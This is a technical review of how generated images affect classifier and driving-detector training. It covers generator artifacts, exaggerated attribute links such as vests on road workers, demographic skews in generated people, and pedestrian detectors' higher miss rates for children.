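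A classifier trained on real photographs recognised generated images fairly well, while classifiers trained on generated images did badly on real ones. This is probably because generated images mostly show easy, typical examples, which the real training photographs also include. If the individual generated pictures had been badly distorted, the classifier trained on real photographs should have done badly on them too.

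*Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data* (Wang, Schmedding and Huber, 2023) found the same imbalance on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. A classifier trained on real images scored 96.3% on real test images and 98.7% on images from StyleGAN-XL, a generator trained on CIFAR-10. Classifiers trained on generated images did much worse on real ones. Wang et al. attribute this mainly to content missing from the generated images, such as a car in the sea. However, they had kept only generated images that another classifier could label with more than 80% confidence. That filter probably removed some unusual images, so the generator may not be the only cause of the missing content.

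### Real photographs with added artifacts

Comparing generators can't fully separate the effect of artifacts from that of missing content, because generated images usually have both. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) came closer to separating the two in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* by adding the artifacts to real photographs.

Researchers first compared images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 with real images retrieved from LAION-2B, the set of captioned web images used to train that generator. They fine-tuned a CLIP model on each set for tasks that included identifying aircraft types. On the aircraft task, the original model scored 64.9% with a final layer fitted to real training images. Fine-tuning on 139,000 generated images raised the score to 68.7%, while the same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. It took 500,000 generated images to match the score from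 15,000 retrieved ones.

The next step was to add random noise to the retrieved photographs and have Stable Diffusion remove it. A strength setting, γ, ran from 0.1 to 1.0. In simplified form, the noisy image is

x(γ) = a·x + b·noise,

where a falls and b rises as γ increases. At low strength, the generator restores most of the original picture. At high strength, it has to invent more of it.

The noise destroys small details first. In natural photographs, the strength of a wave falls off roughly as C/f^α, where f is its frequency and C and α are constants. Random noise is about equally strong at every frequency. The original signal therefore stands out only where a·C/f^α is greater than b, which means at frequencies below

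f* = (a·C/b)^(1/α).

If α is 1, doubling b/a halves f*, and more of the fine detail disappears. Stable Diffusion adds noise to a compressed version of the image, so this calculation is only a rough guide. Still, it helps explain why a cat still looks like a cat after heavy processing, while an aircraft may end up with different engines.

Whether generator artifacts harm a classifier depends on the categories. A real Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing and two sets of wheels at the rear. If the generator redraws these parts wrongly, the picture still looks like an airliner and keeps its A320 label, so the classifier learns false details about the A320. Engines and wheels became visibly distorted at a strength of about 0.6, but aircraft accuracy was lower than with untouched retrieved images at every strength tested, so subtler artifacts also did harm.

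On ImageNet, accuracy did not clearly fall until the strength reached 0.5. Some ImageNet categories are also hard to tell apart, but many differ in overall shape or setting, so a slightly wrong texture matters less for them.

Missing or wrong content matters as well. At a strength of 0.5, the processed photographs had heavy artifacts but kept their original content, and made considerably better training data than images generated from scratch. Processed aircraft photographs remained better training data even after the engines had changed. Geng and colleagues suggest that these photographs still had the overall composition of real pictures.

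Automatic quality scores did not reveal some of these faults. The researchers had kept the 30% of images in each category with the highest CLIP similarity to the category name. Several generated "flutes" that looked obviously wrong to people scored between 0.263 and 0.285, above the 0.249 cut-off for retrieved flute images. On average, generated images scored higher than retrieved ones, although they were worse for training.

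### Good features and poor decisions

An earlier result looks much more favourable to generated data in *Fake it till you make it* (2022). Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make a copy of ImageNet with all 1,000 categories and about 1.3 million images. A classifier trained only on the copy scored 42.9% on real ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.1% and 80.1% for two models trained on real photographs.

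Then they discarded the classifier's final layer and kept the rest of the network as a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers. For each of ten other datasets, they trained a new final layer on real images. The features learned from generated images averaged 68.4%, slightly above the 65.7% and 66.5% of the two models trained on real images. The features from generated images did better on aircraft (55.3%, against 48.9% and 46.8%) but worse on pets (88.7%, against 92.3% and 93.0%).

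The result shows that a network can learn useful features from generated images, but the small average lead doesn't show that those images are better than real ones. The two models trained on real images seem to be published networks with their own training recipes, so the images weren't the only difference. Stable Diffusion was also trained on a far larger collection of real pictures than ImageNet, and the classifier benefited from that indirectly.

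These findings are compatible because they test different parts of the network. A feature extractor can learn to represent wings, wheels and fur from imperfect pictures, but training the final layer to separate categories requires the right examples. When Sariyildiz and colleagues fitted a new final layer to real ImageNet photographs, their best model reached 70.4%. Geng and colleagues found a similar pattern on aircraft. Models trained on 15,000 retrieved images and on 500,000 generated images both reached roughly 72% accuracy with a final layer fitted to real images. Without that step, the scores were 39.5% for the retrieved images and 28.9% for the generated ones.

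A developer could therefore pretrain on generated data and finish training on real data, much as Qraitem and colleagues did to avoid bias. But generated images are most needed for the objects with the fewest real images, so there would be little real data for that last stage. Sariyildiz and colleagues also used a generator from 2022, the same year as the best model in the newer comparison, so we can't tell from their result whether features learned from Qwen-Image would transfer as well.

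Adamkiewicz and colleagues' comparison between generators also has a weakness. Most image generators have a guidance setting that controls how closely they follow the prompt, and high values tend to make the images more alike. When the researchers lowered this setting from 7.5 to 2.0 with the same prompts, accuracy on real ImageNet rose from 26.2% to 42.9%. They used 2.0 for all the full-size models, which is sensible but may suit some better than others. The decline might have been smaller if they had tuned it for each model.

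Generating more images can also help, up to a point. On a 100-category version of ImageNet, Sariyildiz and colleagues raised accuracy from 64.8% to 72.4% by generating ten times as many images. With fifty times as many, accuracy reached 73.3%, well below the 87.4% reached by training on the original number of real photographs.

### Video generators that follow a driving layout

Adamkiewicz and colleagues did not test driving footage or private generators, and they caution that other tasks or larger training sets could show different trends. Applying their results to driving is therefore partly guesswork. The collapse under class-name prompts is probably the least transferable result, because a layout taken from a recorded drive is more like a detailed caption than the single word "car", and it supplies much of the variety in where objects appear.

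Diversity could still collapse, but only in what the layout leaves open. A box labelled "pedestrian" fixes a person's position and size but not their clothing, posture or what they are carrying. If the generator fills most boxes with an ordinary adult walking upright, the street layout will be realistic but the people too uniform. Reusing the same drive could also limit variety, because its weather versions all share the same traffic, much as five images from one caption repeat the same scene.

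The texture problem could carry over more easily, since a layout doesn't specify texture either. But the video generator, unlike the image models in these experiments, is trained further on driving footage, and thousands of hours of ordinary road video might make its output look less like its polished pretraining data. Compression is harder to avoid if the generator uses an autoencoder, and a detector that relies on fine detail would then learn from a degraded version of that detail.

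How much this matters depends on what the detector has to recognise. It should still recognise a nearby lorry with slightly wrong paintwork, because the lorry's outline is large and distinctive. Telling a police car from a taxi, or reading a distant traffic light, is more like telling aircraft types apart, because the answer may depend on a few pixels. The harm should also be larger when generated data makes up most of the training set, as it does for rare objects.

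The digital-twin test is the driving result closest to these experiments, and it is fairly encouraging, since DETR3D lost only about three points with generated images. But those images had an unusually good layout because they came from a reconstructed region, and the study didn't compare successive generators. A developer could check whether a newer generator is better by rendering the same recorded layouts with the old and new versions, training the same detector on each set alone, and testing both detectors on real footage. Counting errors separately for distant objects and for easily confused categories would show whether the texture problem had carried over.

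## Attributes that generators link: an audit of generated cars

A generator can produce two attributes often enough and still link them more closely than they are linked in reality. It might produce plenty of road workers and plenty of bright vests, but put nearly every vest on a road worker. Counting workers and vests separately wouldn't reveal the problem, and a detector trained on the images could learn to detect the vest instead of the person.

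Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, measured links of this kind in generated pictures of everyday objects, including cars.

### Prompts with and without demographic words

The researchers used five image generators (GPT Image-1, Imagen 4, FLUX.2 Pro, Qwen-Image and SDXL) to make images of eight kinds of object. The plain prompt for a car was "car, one product only, no people". Nine other prompts each added a group, as in "car for women", covering three age groups, men and women, and four ethnic groups. Each generator made 20 images per prompt, for a total of 8,000.

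A vision-language model then described each image by eight attributes. For cars, these included colour, body type, headlights and wheels. One of the researchers, who had not worked on this step, checked 1,040 of the descriptions and agreed with 92.3% of them.

Both of the study's divergence scores use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P·log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q·log₂(Q/M).

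The divergence is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when they have no values in common. If one prompt produces only sedans and another produces half sedans and half hatchbacks, the divergence is 0.31.

The Base vs. Demographic Divergence Score (BDS) measures how much the cars generated for one group differ from those generated with the plain prompt, averaged over all attributes. The Cross-Demographic Disparity Score (CDS) measures how much the groups' cars differ from each other, averaged over every pair of groups within age, gender or ethnicity.

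### Which car attributes shifted

Car body type had the highest possible CDS for gender, 1.000, because the cars for men and the cars for women had no body types in common. Most cars for men were sedans, and those for women were compact cars or hatchbacks. The score for age was 0.667, which results when two of the three pairs of age groups share no body types and the third pair matches exactly. The score for ethnicity was only 0.224. These three scores come from GPT Image-1 alone, since the researchers chose attributes separately for each generator. A similar attribute, "body style", covered three of the other generators and had a gender score of 0.602.

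The table gives some of the largest shifts for cars, with the share of the 20 images that had the most common value.

| Generator | Words added | Attribute | Plain prompt | With the added words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image-1 | for young adults | Body | Sedan (100%) | Hatchback (100%) |
| GPT Image-1 | for Black people | Body | Sedan (100%) | SUV (95%) |
| GPT Image-1 | for women | Headlights | Sleek (100%) | Round (90%) |
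| Qwen-Image | for women | Body | Coupe (90%) | Hatchback (90%) |
| Qwen-Image | for White people | Colour | Silver (95%) | White (100%) |

Across all eight objects, images from the plain prompt were closest to those for middle-aged people (an average BDS of 0.222) and White people (0.234), and furthest from those for elderly people (0.302) and women (0.295). For cars alone, averaging the paper's scores for the five generators puts middle-aged people (0.226) and men (0.229) closest and elderly people (0.361) furthest.

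Small differences between these scores mean little, because even two batches of 20 images from the same prompt would differ somewhat. SDXL's scores averaged about 0.2, but only 18 of its 72 shifts were statistically significant, compared with 70 of 72 for GPT Image-1. In addition, 56.4% of SDXL's images did not follow the instruction to show one product and no people, which made its output look more varied.

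Choi and colleagues report 852 cases in which all 20 images shared an attribute value, and describe them as 26.6% of all combinations of generator, object and group. There are only 400 such combinations, even with the plain prompt included. The percentage is correct only if each of the eight attributes is counted separately, which gives 3,200 combinations. Some of those attributes, such as whether the background contains text, could easily be the same in all 20 images without any stereotype.

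The study compared prompts with each other, not with photographs of real cars, so a high score doesn't prove that a link is stronger than in reality. Some links may still be exaggerated, since young adults don't all drive hatchbacks. The images showed single products, not driving scenes, and the researchers did not train a downstream model on them.

Adding a few words to the prompt changed parts of the picture that the prompt never mentioned, and the same could happen with driving images. A developer has no need to ask a driving generator for a "car for women", but may well ask for a road worker or a delivery rider, and those words could determine what the person wears.

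Asking a generator to avoid stereotypes doesn't reliably make its images more varied. In a smaller test with three generators, adding "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompt reduced CDS by 30.9% on average. Images within each group became more varied with FLUX.2 Pro but more uniform with GPT Image-1 and Qwen-Image, and GPT Image-1's cars for men and women converged on a single default. The changes in variety were not statistically significant overall, but a developer who tries this should check that the new prompt hasn't replaced one fixed choice with another.

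### How a link becomes a shortcut

Suppose 60% of real road workers wear bright vests, but 98% of those in a set of generated images do. The invented counts below describe 1,000 people in each setting.

| | Real roads | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Road workers with a vest | 60 | 98 |
| Road workers without a vest | 40 | 2 |
| Other people with a vest | 40 | 2 |
| Other people without a vest | 860 | 898 |

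Both settings have 100 road workers and 100 vests, so the generator draws each as often as it should. Only the pairing is wrong. A standard measure of pairing is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a)·p(b))] / (−log p(a, b)).

Here p(a) and p(b) are the shares of people with each attribute, and p(a, b) is the share with both. The result is 0 if the attributes are independent and 1 if they always occur together. In this example it rises from 0.64 on real roads to 0.98 in the generated images.

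Training on these images does little to make a detector learn anything about workers beyond the vest. A detector that responded only to vests would find 98 of the 100 generated workers, and the two it missed would add little to its training error. On real roads, it would find only 60 in 100 workers. The vest is on the worker's body, so it helps the detector place the box as well as choose the category.

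A real detector would probably learn some other cues too. Suppose it finds 95% of workers with a vest and 60% of those without. Its recall, the share of workers it finds, is then

- on generated tests: 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 94.3%
- on real roads: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 81.0%.

The difference of 13.3 points equals (0.98 − 0.60) × (0.95 − 0.60). The first factor is how much the generator exaggerates the link, and the second is how much the detector relies on the vest. If either is zero, the generated test is accurate. Of the 19 workers in every hundred that the detector misses on real roads, 16 have no vest. If developers train later generators on such images, the link may grow stronger each round.

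### Measured reliance on surroundings and neighbours

The measured result closest to driving comes from a vehicle classifier. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) built a set of generated pictures of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in city, highway, countryside and off-road settings. During training, each vehicle type appeared in only two of the four settings. When the researchers swapped the settings at test time, accuracy was 37.9%, and it was 9.5% for the worst combination of vehicle and setting.

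A classifier that used only the setting would have scored zero, because it would always have chosen a vehicle type that was paired with that setting in training. So the classifier had learned something about the vehicles, but the setting often overrode it. When the researchers cut out the vehicles and pasted them onto other backgrounds at random during training, accuracy rose to 95.3%, and to 87.2% for the worst combination. The original pictures had therefore contained enough information to identify the vehicles.

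This experiment shows how a classifier can use a very strong link, but not how strong a generator's own links are, since the researchers imposed this one. The test pictures were also generated. As Roder and Schweighofer acknowledge, swapping backgrounds doesn't remove misleading cues on the object itself, which would include the vest.

Evidence from object detectors is more reassuring about generated data. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used NPMI to sort real photographs by whether an object appeared with its usual neighbours, such as a toaster with a microwave, or with unusual ones. Co-DINO, a detector with standard training, scored 53.2 out of 100 with usual neighbours and 44.0 with unusual ones. Part of that gap may reflect harder photographs, but the researchers also tested a classifier on generated scenes of objects that never appear together in its training photographs.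 It recognised 67% of the target objects in those scenes and 98% when they appeared alone. People recognised 97% and 98% respectively, so the objects were clear enough to see.

Adding generated objects to Co-DINO's training did not make it more dependent on neighbouring objects. With XPaste, a method that pastes generated objects into photographs, the gap on real photographs was 9.0 points, compared with 9.2 for standard training. On generated test scenes, the gap fell from 6.3 points to 1.7. XPaste selects objects regardless of what the photograph already shows, which probably weakens the usual links between objects. This result doesn't show that generators that draw whole scenes avoid the problem, because they also determine many of the neighbouring objects.

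Generators can even help break links if developers choose the combinations deliberately. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, generated images that combine an object with elements usually found with other classes, then retrained a classifier on them. Gairola and colleagues pasted in objects that rarely occur with the main one. This and a method that reuses objects from real photographs together raised Co-DINO's score for objects with unusual neighbours from 44.2 to 45.5 and its overall score from 52.1 to 52.9.

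None of these experiments uses driving scenes. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, lists scene composition among the differences that make detectors trained on synthetic data do worse on real images, but this doesn't show how much a driving detector relies on links its generator exaggerated. A recorded layout also keeps many of the real links between objects and places, but not the links between a person's role and clothing, which the experiments above mostly don't test.

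### Penalising reliance on the wrong pixels

Another remedy changes the training objective. In *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026) discourage the model from relying on pixels outside the target object. They can do this because whoever makes a synthetic image can often tell which pixels belong to that object.

The method needs a mask M, which is 1 for pixels of the target and 0 elsewhere. In the version for generated data, an image generator edits a real photograph and is meant to leave the target unchanged. Nobody has to draw the mask by hand, because software compares the two pictures and sets M to 0 wherever the colour has changed by more than an automatically chosen threshold.

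The training loss is

L = L_class + α·L_PG, with L_PG = ‖(1 − M) ⊙ ∇ₓ f_y(x)‖².

L_class is the ordinary classification loss, and f_y(x) is the model's score for the correct class y on image x. The gradient ∇ₓ f_y(x) measures how sensitive that score is to small changes in each pixel. Multiplying it pixel by pixel (⊙) by 1 − M keeps only the values at edited pixels, and the penalty is the sum of their squares. The constant α sets the penalty's strength.

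Suppose a picture has one bird pixel b and one edited background pixel g, and the model's score is 2b + g. The gradient is 2 at the bird pixel and 1 at the background pixel. The penalty is the square of the background gradient, 1² = 1. If training changes the score to 2b, the penalty falls to 0.

The researchers also tested images made by pasting a rectangle from one photograph, A, onto another, B. M is then 1 inside the rectangle, and the loss penalises each class for relying on the other photograph's pixels:

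L_PG = ‖(1 − M) ⊙ ∇ₓ f_A(x) + M ⊙ ∇ₓ f_B(x)‖².

The table compares training on the same kind of synthetic data with and without the penalty. All scores are out of 100, but the tasks use different measures.

| Task | Synthetic data | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating birds (VGG16) | Mixed photographs | 62.3 | 65.1 |
| Locating birds (SAT) | Mixed photographs | 91.5 | 92.1 |
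| Locating actions in video | Mixed body-joint positions | 38.0 | 39.7 |
| Naming bird species | Generator-edited photographs | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| Naming wild animals | Generator-edited photographs | 83.5 | 84.4 |
| Telling waterbirds from landbirds | Generator-edited photographs | 71.4 | 80.7 |

The last row shows by far the largest gain, 9.3 points (9.6 in the paper's text). That task uses Waterbirds, a dataset built so that bird type strongly correlates with a land or water background. The penalty therefore helped most where a misleading background was the main problem. In the first row, the gain came from looser matches between predicted and true boxes, but under the strictest matching rule the score fell from 28.6 to 23.1.

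The mask seems to matter. In the first task, penalising random pixels gave 60.5 and penalising every pixel gave 61.1, both below the 62.3 without a penalty. Moderate errors in the mask did little harm, as growing or shrinking the target area by 30% lowered accuracy on Waterbirds by less than a point. This tolerance is useful because only some of the automatic masks capture the target accurately, as Nagano and colleagues admit.

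They did not test on driving data or with an ordinary object detector. When a generator draws a whole driving frame, there is no original photograph to compare it with, but the boxes in the layout could serve as rough masks. Some surroundings are useful to a driving detector, since a pavement makes a distant, blurred shape more likely to be a pedestrian. A penalty on everything outside the box could make such pedestrians harder to find.

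The method wouldn't fix the vest problem without a change. The vest belongs to the road worker, so its pixels count as part of the target and the detector can rely on them without penalty. A developer could use a generator to replace the vest with a dark jacket in some images. The penalty would then discourage the detector from using the clothing, because those are the pixels that changed. Even without the penalty, these images would add the vestless workers that the training set lacked. Making the same edit to real test images would show how much the detector depends on the vest. The developer would also need to replace some vests with different vests, to check that the editing itself isn't causing the misses.

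## Which pedestrians detectors miss, and which people generators draw

Detectors trained on real footage already miss some pedestrians more often than others, and training on images from a generator that rarely draws those people could widen the gap. Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested eight published detectors on four sets of real street images for *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, a paper they later revised and renamed *Bias Behind the Wheel*.

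Annotators labelled 20,115 people as adults or children and 16,070 as male or female, all at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. The 3,513 skin-tone labels came from an earlier study and covered only one of the four datasets, the American BDD100K. A person counted as missed if none of the detector's boxes overlapped the true box by more than half, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

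In the latest version of the paper, the detectors missed about 44% of children on average, which is 20.14 percentage points higher than the rate for adults. The table gives the rates for each detector. The adult figures come from a random 80% of the labelled adults.

| Detector | Type | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | General | 5.1% | 26.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | General | 5.2% | 26.1% |
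| YOLOX | General | 12.7% | 42.5% |
| RetinaNet | General | 14.3% | 44.3% |
| MGAN | Pedestrian | 33.2% | 46.5% |
| ALFNet | Pedestrian | 36.4% | 53.5% |
| CSP | Pedestrian | 37.5% | 50.4% |
| PRNet | Pedestrian | 44.4% | 61.3% |

The two best detectors missed children about five times as often as adults. Their overall scores don't show this because labelled adults outnumber labelled children 33 to 1.

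Li and colleagues attribute the gap to size, since children's boxes tend to be smaller, as do those of pedestrians that detectors miss. That is plausible, but to show that size explains the whole gap, they would have to compare children with adults who are equally tall in the image. The researchers also tested the detectors on as few as 20% of the adults, and the gap remained. This rules out an effect of the test set's proportions, but it doesn't show whether more children in the training data would help.

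The detectors missed men and women about equally often by day, but at night their miss rate was 3.37 percentage points higher for women. In the first version of the paper, the gap between children and adults also grew at night, from 22 to 27 points, although the night-time set contained only 68 labelled children. Rain made detection worse for everyone but hardly changed the gaps.

### The skin-tone gap that disappeared

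The paper's original title came from a finding that detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.52 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones. Almost all of that gap came from YOLOX and RetinaNet, which each missed exactly 38.78% of dark-skinned pedestrians, compared with 8.08% and 10.76% of light-skinned ones, respectively. The other six detectors had an average gap of about a quarter of a percentage point.

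In the latest version, YOLOX and RetinaNet miss 2% to 6% of dark-skinned pedestrians at every level of image contrast, and the average difference between the groups is only 0.44 points. The earlier figures probably reflect a processing error, because two different detectors are unlikely to miss exactly the same share by chance.

The skin-tone labels came from Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), who had also reported a gap in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*. They tested eight detectors on 387 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned pedestrians. Average precision was 67.1 for light-skinned people and 55.9 for dark-skinned people when a correct box had to overlap the true one by 75%, and 92.0 and 91.4 when 50% was enough. The detectors were about equally good at finding both groups but placed their boxes less accurately around dark-skinned people.

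Li and colleagues used the 50% rule, so the two studies agree more than their original titles suggest. The less accurate boxes could still matter if a car uses them to estimate a person's distance. But the test included only 100 dark-skinned people, and Wilson and colleagues calculated that their estimate for that group could be off by as much as 17 points.

Neither study provides much evidence on how skin tone affects detection at a distance. Annotators often couldn't agree on the skin tone of small figures, so Wilson and colleagues kept only boxes of at least 10,000 pixels, roughly a person 200 pixels tall and 50 wide. There may also be a gap in low light, where an earlier study cited in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) found that precision was 2.8% lower for darker-skinned people.

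Street photographs make it hard to isolate the effect of any one trait, because the people in them also differ in distance, lighting and clothing. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) therefore supplemented real photographs with scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator where they could change the pedestrians and weather separately. They found that the effects of skin tone and body size depended partly on the mix of people in the scene.

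Posture also affects detection. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors on nearly 195,000 pedestrians and found more misses among people with their legs together, with straight arms or seen from the side. Misses increased most when the lower body was hidden. At a confidence cut-off of 0.5, the detector CSP's miss rate was about 24 percentage points higher for people with a hidden ankle than for people with a visible one. For a hidden eye, the difference was about five points. The study didn't examine wheelchair users separately, but parts of a wheelchair can hide the legs, so detectors may miss wheelchair users more often too.

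### Who appears in generated emergencies

Text-to-image models have strong defaults for who appears in a scene. *EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on prompts for six kinds of emergency, including a car accident and a fall on a city street. The table covers prompts that didn't specify the people's age, gender or skin tone.

| Group | Person in danger | Nearest bystander |
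|---|---|---|
| Men | 85.67% | 68.96% |
| Women | 14.33% | 31.04% |
| Young | 35.11% | 37.31% |
| Middle-aged | 57.03% | 59.25% |
| Older | 7.86% | 3.43% |
| Light skin | 27.04% | 43.35% |
| Medium skin | 68.16% | 50.32% |
| Dark skin | 4.81% | 6.33% |

To summarise the skew, the researchers calculated how far each group's share p was from an equal split among n groups:

score = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − 1/n|.

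Men made up 85.67% of the people in danger, a gap of 35.67 points from an even split. Among bystanders, the gap was 18.96 points. Averaging the two gaps gives a gender score of 27.32.

Averaged over gender, age and skin tone, the score was 22.13 for emergencies and 13.82 for matching ordinary scenes, and it was higher in emergencies for each trait. This matters to developers of driving systems, who want generated data mainly for dangerous events. An audit of ordinary street scenes could underestimate how skewed the generated accidents are.

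Scores also varied widely by generator, from 17.55 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image to 37.12 for Qwen-Image-2512. Qwen-Image-2512's gender score was 44.74 out of a maximum of 50, which a generator would get if about 95% of the people it drew were of one sex.

An equal split is a questionable standard, because old people and dark-skinned people do not necessarily each make up a third of the people on a real street. The labels are also uncertain. Three AI models assigned them by majority vote, and the reported 88.20% agreement with human annotators is for what people were doing, not their age or skin tone. The study also had no category for children, the group that detectors miss most.

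### Children and wheelchair users in generated pictures

Audits of generated images differ on how often children appear. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found that people aged 20 to 39 made up more than 80% of the faces in portraits from six of the eight models it examined. Children and older adults were scarce. In a small audit of generated picture puzzles, *Bongard-RWR+* (2025) counted 12.8% of the people as children. That is well above the 2.9% in Li and colleagues' labelled street images, so generated data could raise the share of children in a training set. Neither audit used prompts meant to produce ordinary traffic.

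The most relevant audits of generated images of disabled people used prompts that explicitly mentioned disability. *Disability Representations* (2024) tested four generators and found that almost every "disabled" person sat in a wheelchair. SDXL Turbo drew a manual wheelchair for 99.9% of disabled men and women, so training data made from such images would include almost no powered wheelchairs.

*Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (2026) analysed 119,680 images and found that generators mostly drew people with mobility impairments as elderly wheelchair users. Men appeared in public places and women largely at home. A developer who wants images of wheelchair users crossing a road could therefore get mostly old men, an unwanted link like those Choi and colleagues found in generated cars.

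Filtering by CLIP similarity, as Geng and colleagues did, could make the images even more uniform. In *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, images with wheelchairs or blindfolds scored highest on this kind of measure, and the groups of images with the most wheelchairs were the least varied. A developer who keeps only the best matches is most likely to keep the stereotyped images.

These studies don't show how often a wheelchair user appears when the prompt mentions only a busy crossing. A developer of driving systems needs that figure and would have to count the people in its own generated footage to get it.

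### From the generator's people to the detector's errors

The results for detectors and generators match only in part. Generators rarely draw dark-skinned people in emergencies, yet the latest detector results show no overall gap in finding them. Detectors miss many children, but much of that may be because children appear small in the image. Generators also did not contribute to the gaps that Li, Wilson and their colleagues measured, because those detectors were trained on real photographs.

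A skewed generator could still widen those gaps. Suppose a training set has 10,000 real pedestrians, 300 of them children, and a developer adds 10,000 generated pedestrians, only 100 of them children. The number of children rises to 400, but their share falls from 3% to 2%, so they have less influence on the average training error. If the developer instead replaces half of the real pedestrians with generated ones, 1% of them children, the share also falls to 2%, and only 200 children remain. Replacing real data therefore seems riskier than adding generated data to it.

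To measure the effect directly, researchers would train the same detector, for equally long, in several ways:

- on real images alone
- on the same images plus generated pedestrians as the generator draws them by default
- on the same images plus generated pedestrians from groups that are scarce in the real data
- on real images alone, with more weight on those groups.

They would then compare miss rates by group on real images, at the same rate of false alarms and with people of similar height in the image. If C and A are the miss rates for children and adults, with 1 and 0 marking training with and without generated pedestrians, then

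change in gap = (C₁ − A₁) − (C₀ − A₀).

Suppose training on generated data reduces the share of adults a detector misses from 20% to 15%, and the share of children from 40% to 38%. The detector misses fewer people in both groups, but the gap between them has grown from 20 points to 23. A developer should report the miss rate for each group as well as the gap.

Wilson and colleagues tried the last training option, which needs no generator. Tripling the weight on dark-skinned pedestrians raised average precision under the 75% rule for both groups, from 53.5 to 58.3 for dark-skinned pedestrians and from 59.8 to 63.4 for light-skinned pedestrians. The gap shrank by only about a point, less than the variation between training runs.

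Real test images are harder to find for some groups of pedestrians than for others. According to *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), the widely used pedestrian datasets PIE and JAAD don't label children, elderly people or wheelchair users. The paper instead uses BGVP, the only public dataset its researchers knew of with all three labels.

No published experiment seems to make this comparison for a driving detector. *Diffusion Dataset Generation* (2023) used generated images to train pedestrian detectors for real scenes, but its aim was to close the gap between simulated and real images. The claim that a detector misses some pedestrians because the generator left people like them out of its training images is therefore an inference. It is reasonable for groups that are also rare in the real training data, but the size of the effect is unknown.

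### Asking for the missing pedestrians

A controllable generator could also reduce these gaps, because a developer can ask it for more children or wheelchair users. Cheng and colleagues' work generating tree-hauling trucks shows that this approach can work for a rare object, at least after repairs to the generator. A survey, *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), describes a similar repair to Ped-Cross GAN, which generates the movements of people crossing a road. It was trained on unbalanced data, so it mostly produced common movements and failed to capture rare ones such as jogging. Adding training data for the rare movements made its output more varied and realistic.

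The closest test with generated people is less encouraging. *A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2025) added generated images of rare types of pedestrian, including people under 16, to the training data of a model that labels traits such as age. The generated children were boys at first, and replacing half of them with girls hardly changed the results, even though the test set contained girls. The researchers concluded that something else was causing the model's errors. The model starts from images of people already cropped from the scene, so the experiment can't show whether a detector would find more children.

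Balancing works only if the generator can draw the people requested. The problem is clearest in medicine. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) reports that in one large collection of chest X-rays, the rarest combinations of age, sex and race have only 47 to 92 training images, from 26 to 48 patients. A generator trained on so few patients can produce thousands of new images, but they may add little variety beyond those patients.

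A developer of driving systems can check each bounding box and discard images in which the requested wheelchair is missing, but this won't add powered wheelchairs or younger wheelchair users to the remaining images. The generator may also draw the wrong cue for a disability. Generators often put blindfolds on blind people, according to *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, and a detector gains little from learning to spot blindfolded pedestrians.

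If detectors miss small children because they cover few pixels, generating images of large, clear children near the car won't help much. The developer needs images of small, distant children, but generated texture is least reliable and automatic checks are weakest at that size. For instance, Cheng and colleagues checked generated labels only in regions at least 100 pixels across, while Li and colleagues' test included children 50 pixels tall.

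Hand-built simulators avoid part of this difficulty because someone models the person and wheelchair explicitly. *WheelPose* (2024) rendered synthetic wheelchair users in the Unity game engine, and training on them improved detection of real wheelchair users and estimates of their posture. *DiverSim* uses the Unreal engine to produce varied pedestrians, including people with mobility aids. Connected Automated Driving's *Inclusive Simulator for Diverse Synthetic Pedestrian Data Generation* (2024) reports that a project on safety systems for automated vehicles uses DiverSim to balance its training data.

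A developer could combine the two methods by rendering the person and wheelchair in a simulator, then using a generator to make the scene look realistic. The developer would then have to check that the generator hasn't turned a powered wheelchair into a manual one.

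## Generated street views compared across regions

Generated data can leave out places as well as people. A detector trained mainly on generated images of American streets might perform poorly on gravel roads or Japanese stop signs, even if it detects pedestrians well. The most detailed measurements of this problem come from studies of text-to-image models, not driving generators.

### Fifty states and a national prompt

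Beneduce, Luca and Lepri (2026), in *AI's Blind Spots*, examined how FLUX.1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large depict the United States. They prompted both models for a photorealistic street view of each of the 50 states, each state capital and "USA". Each model generated 15,150 images, 150 per prompt.

A separate network, DINOv2, turned each image into a list of numbers that describes its content. The researchers then calculated the Fréchet distance between places. If each image were reduced to a single number, the distance between two places would be

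d = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²,

where m is the average for a place and s is the standard deviation. The distance therefore grows when two places look different on average, and also when the images of one vary more than those of the other.

When the prompt named a state, both models' images differed by region. In FLUX.1-schnell's images, Arizona, Nevada, New Mexico and Utah formed one cluster, and Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and West Virginia formed another. The clusters reflect visual similarity more than location, since California clustered with Florida.

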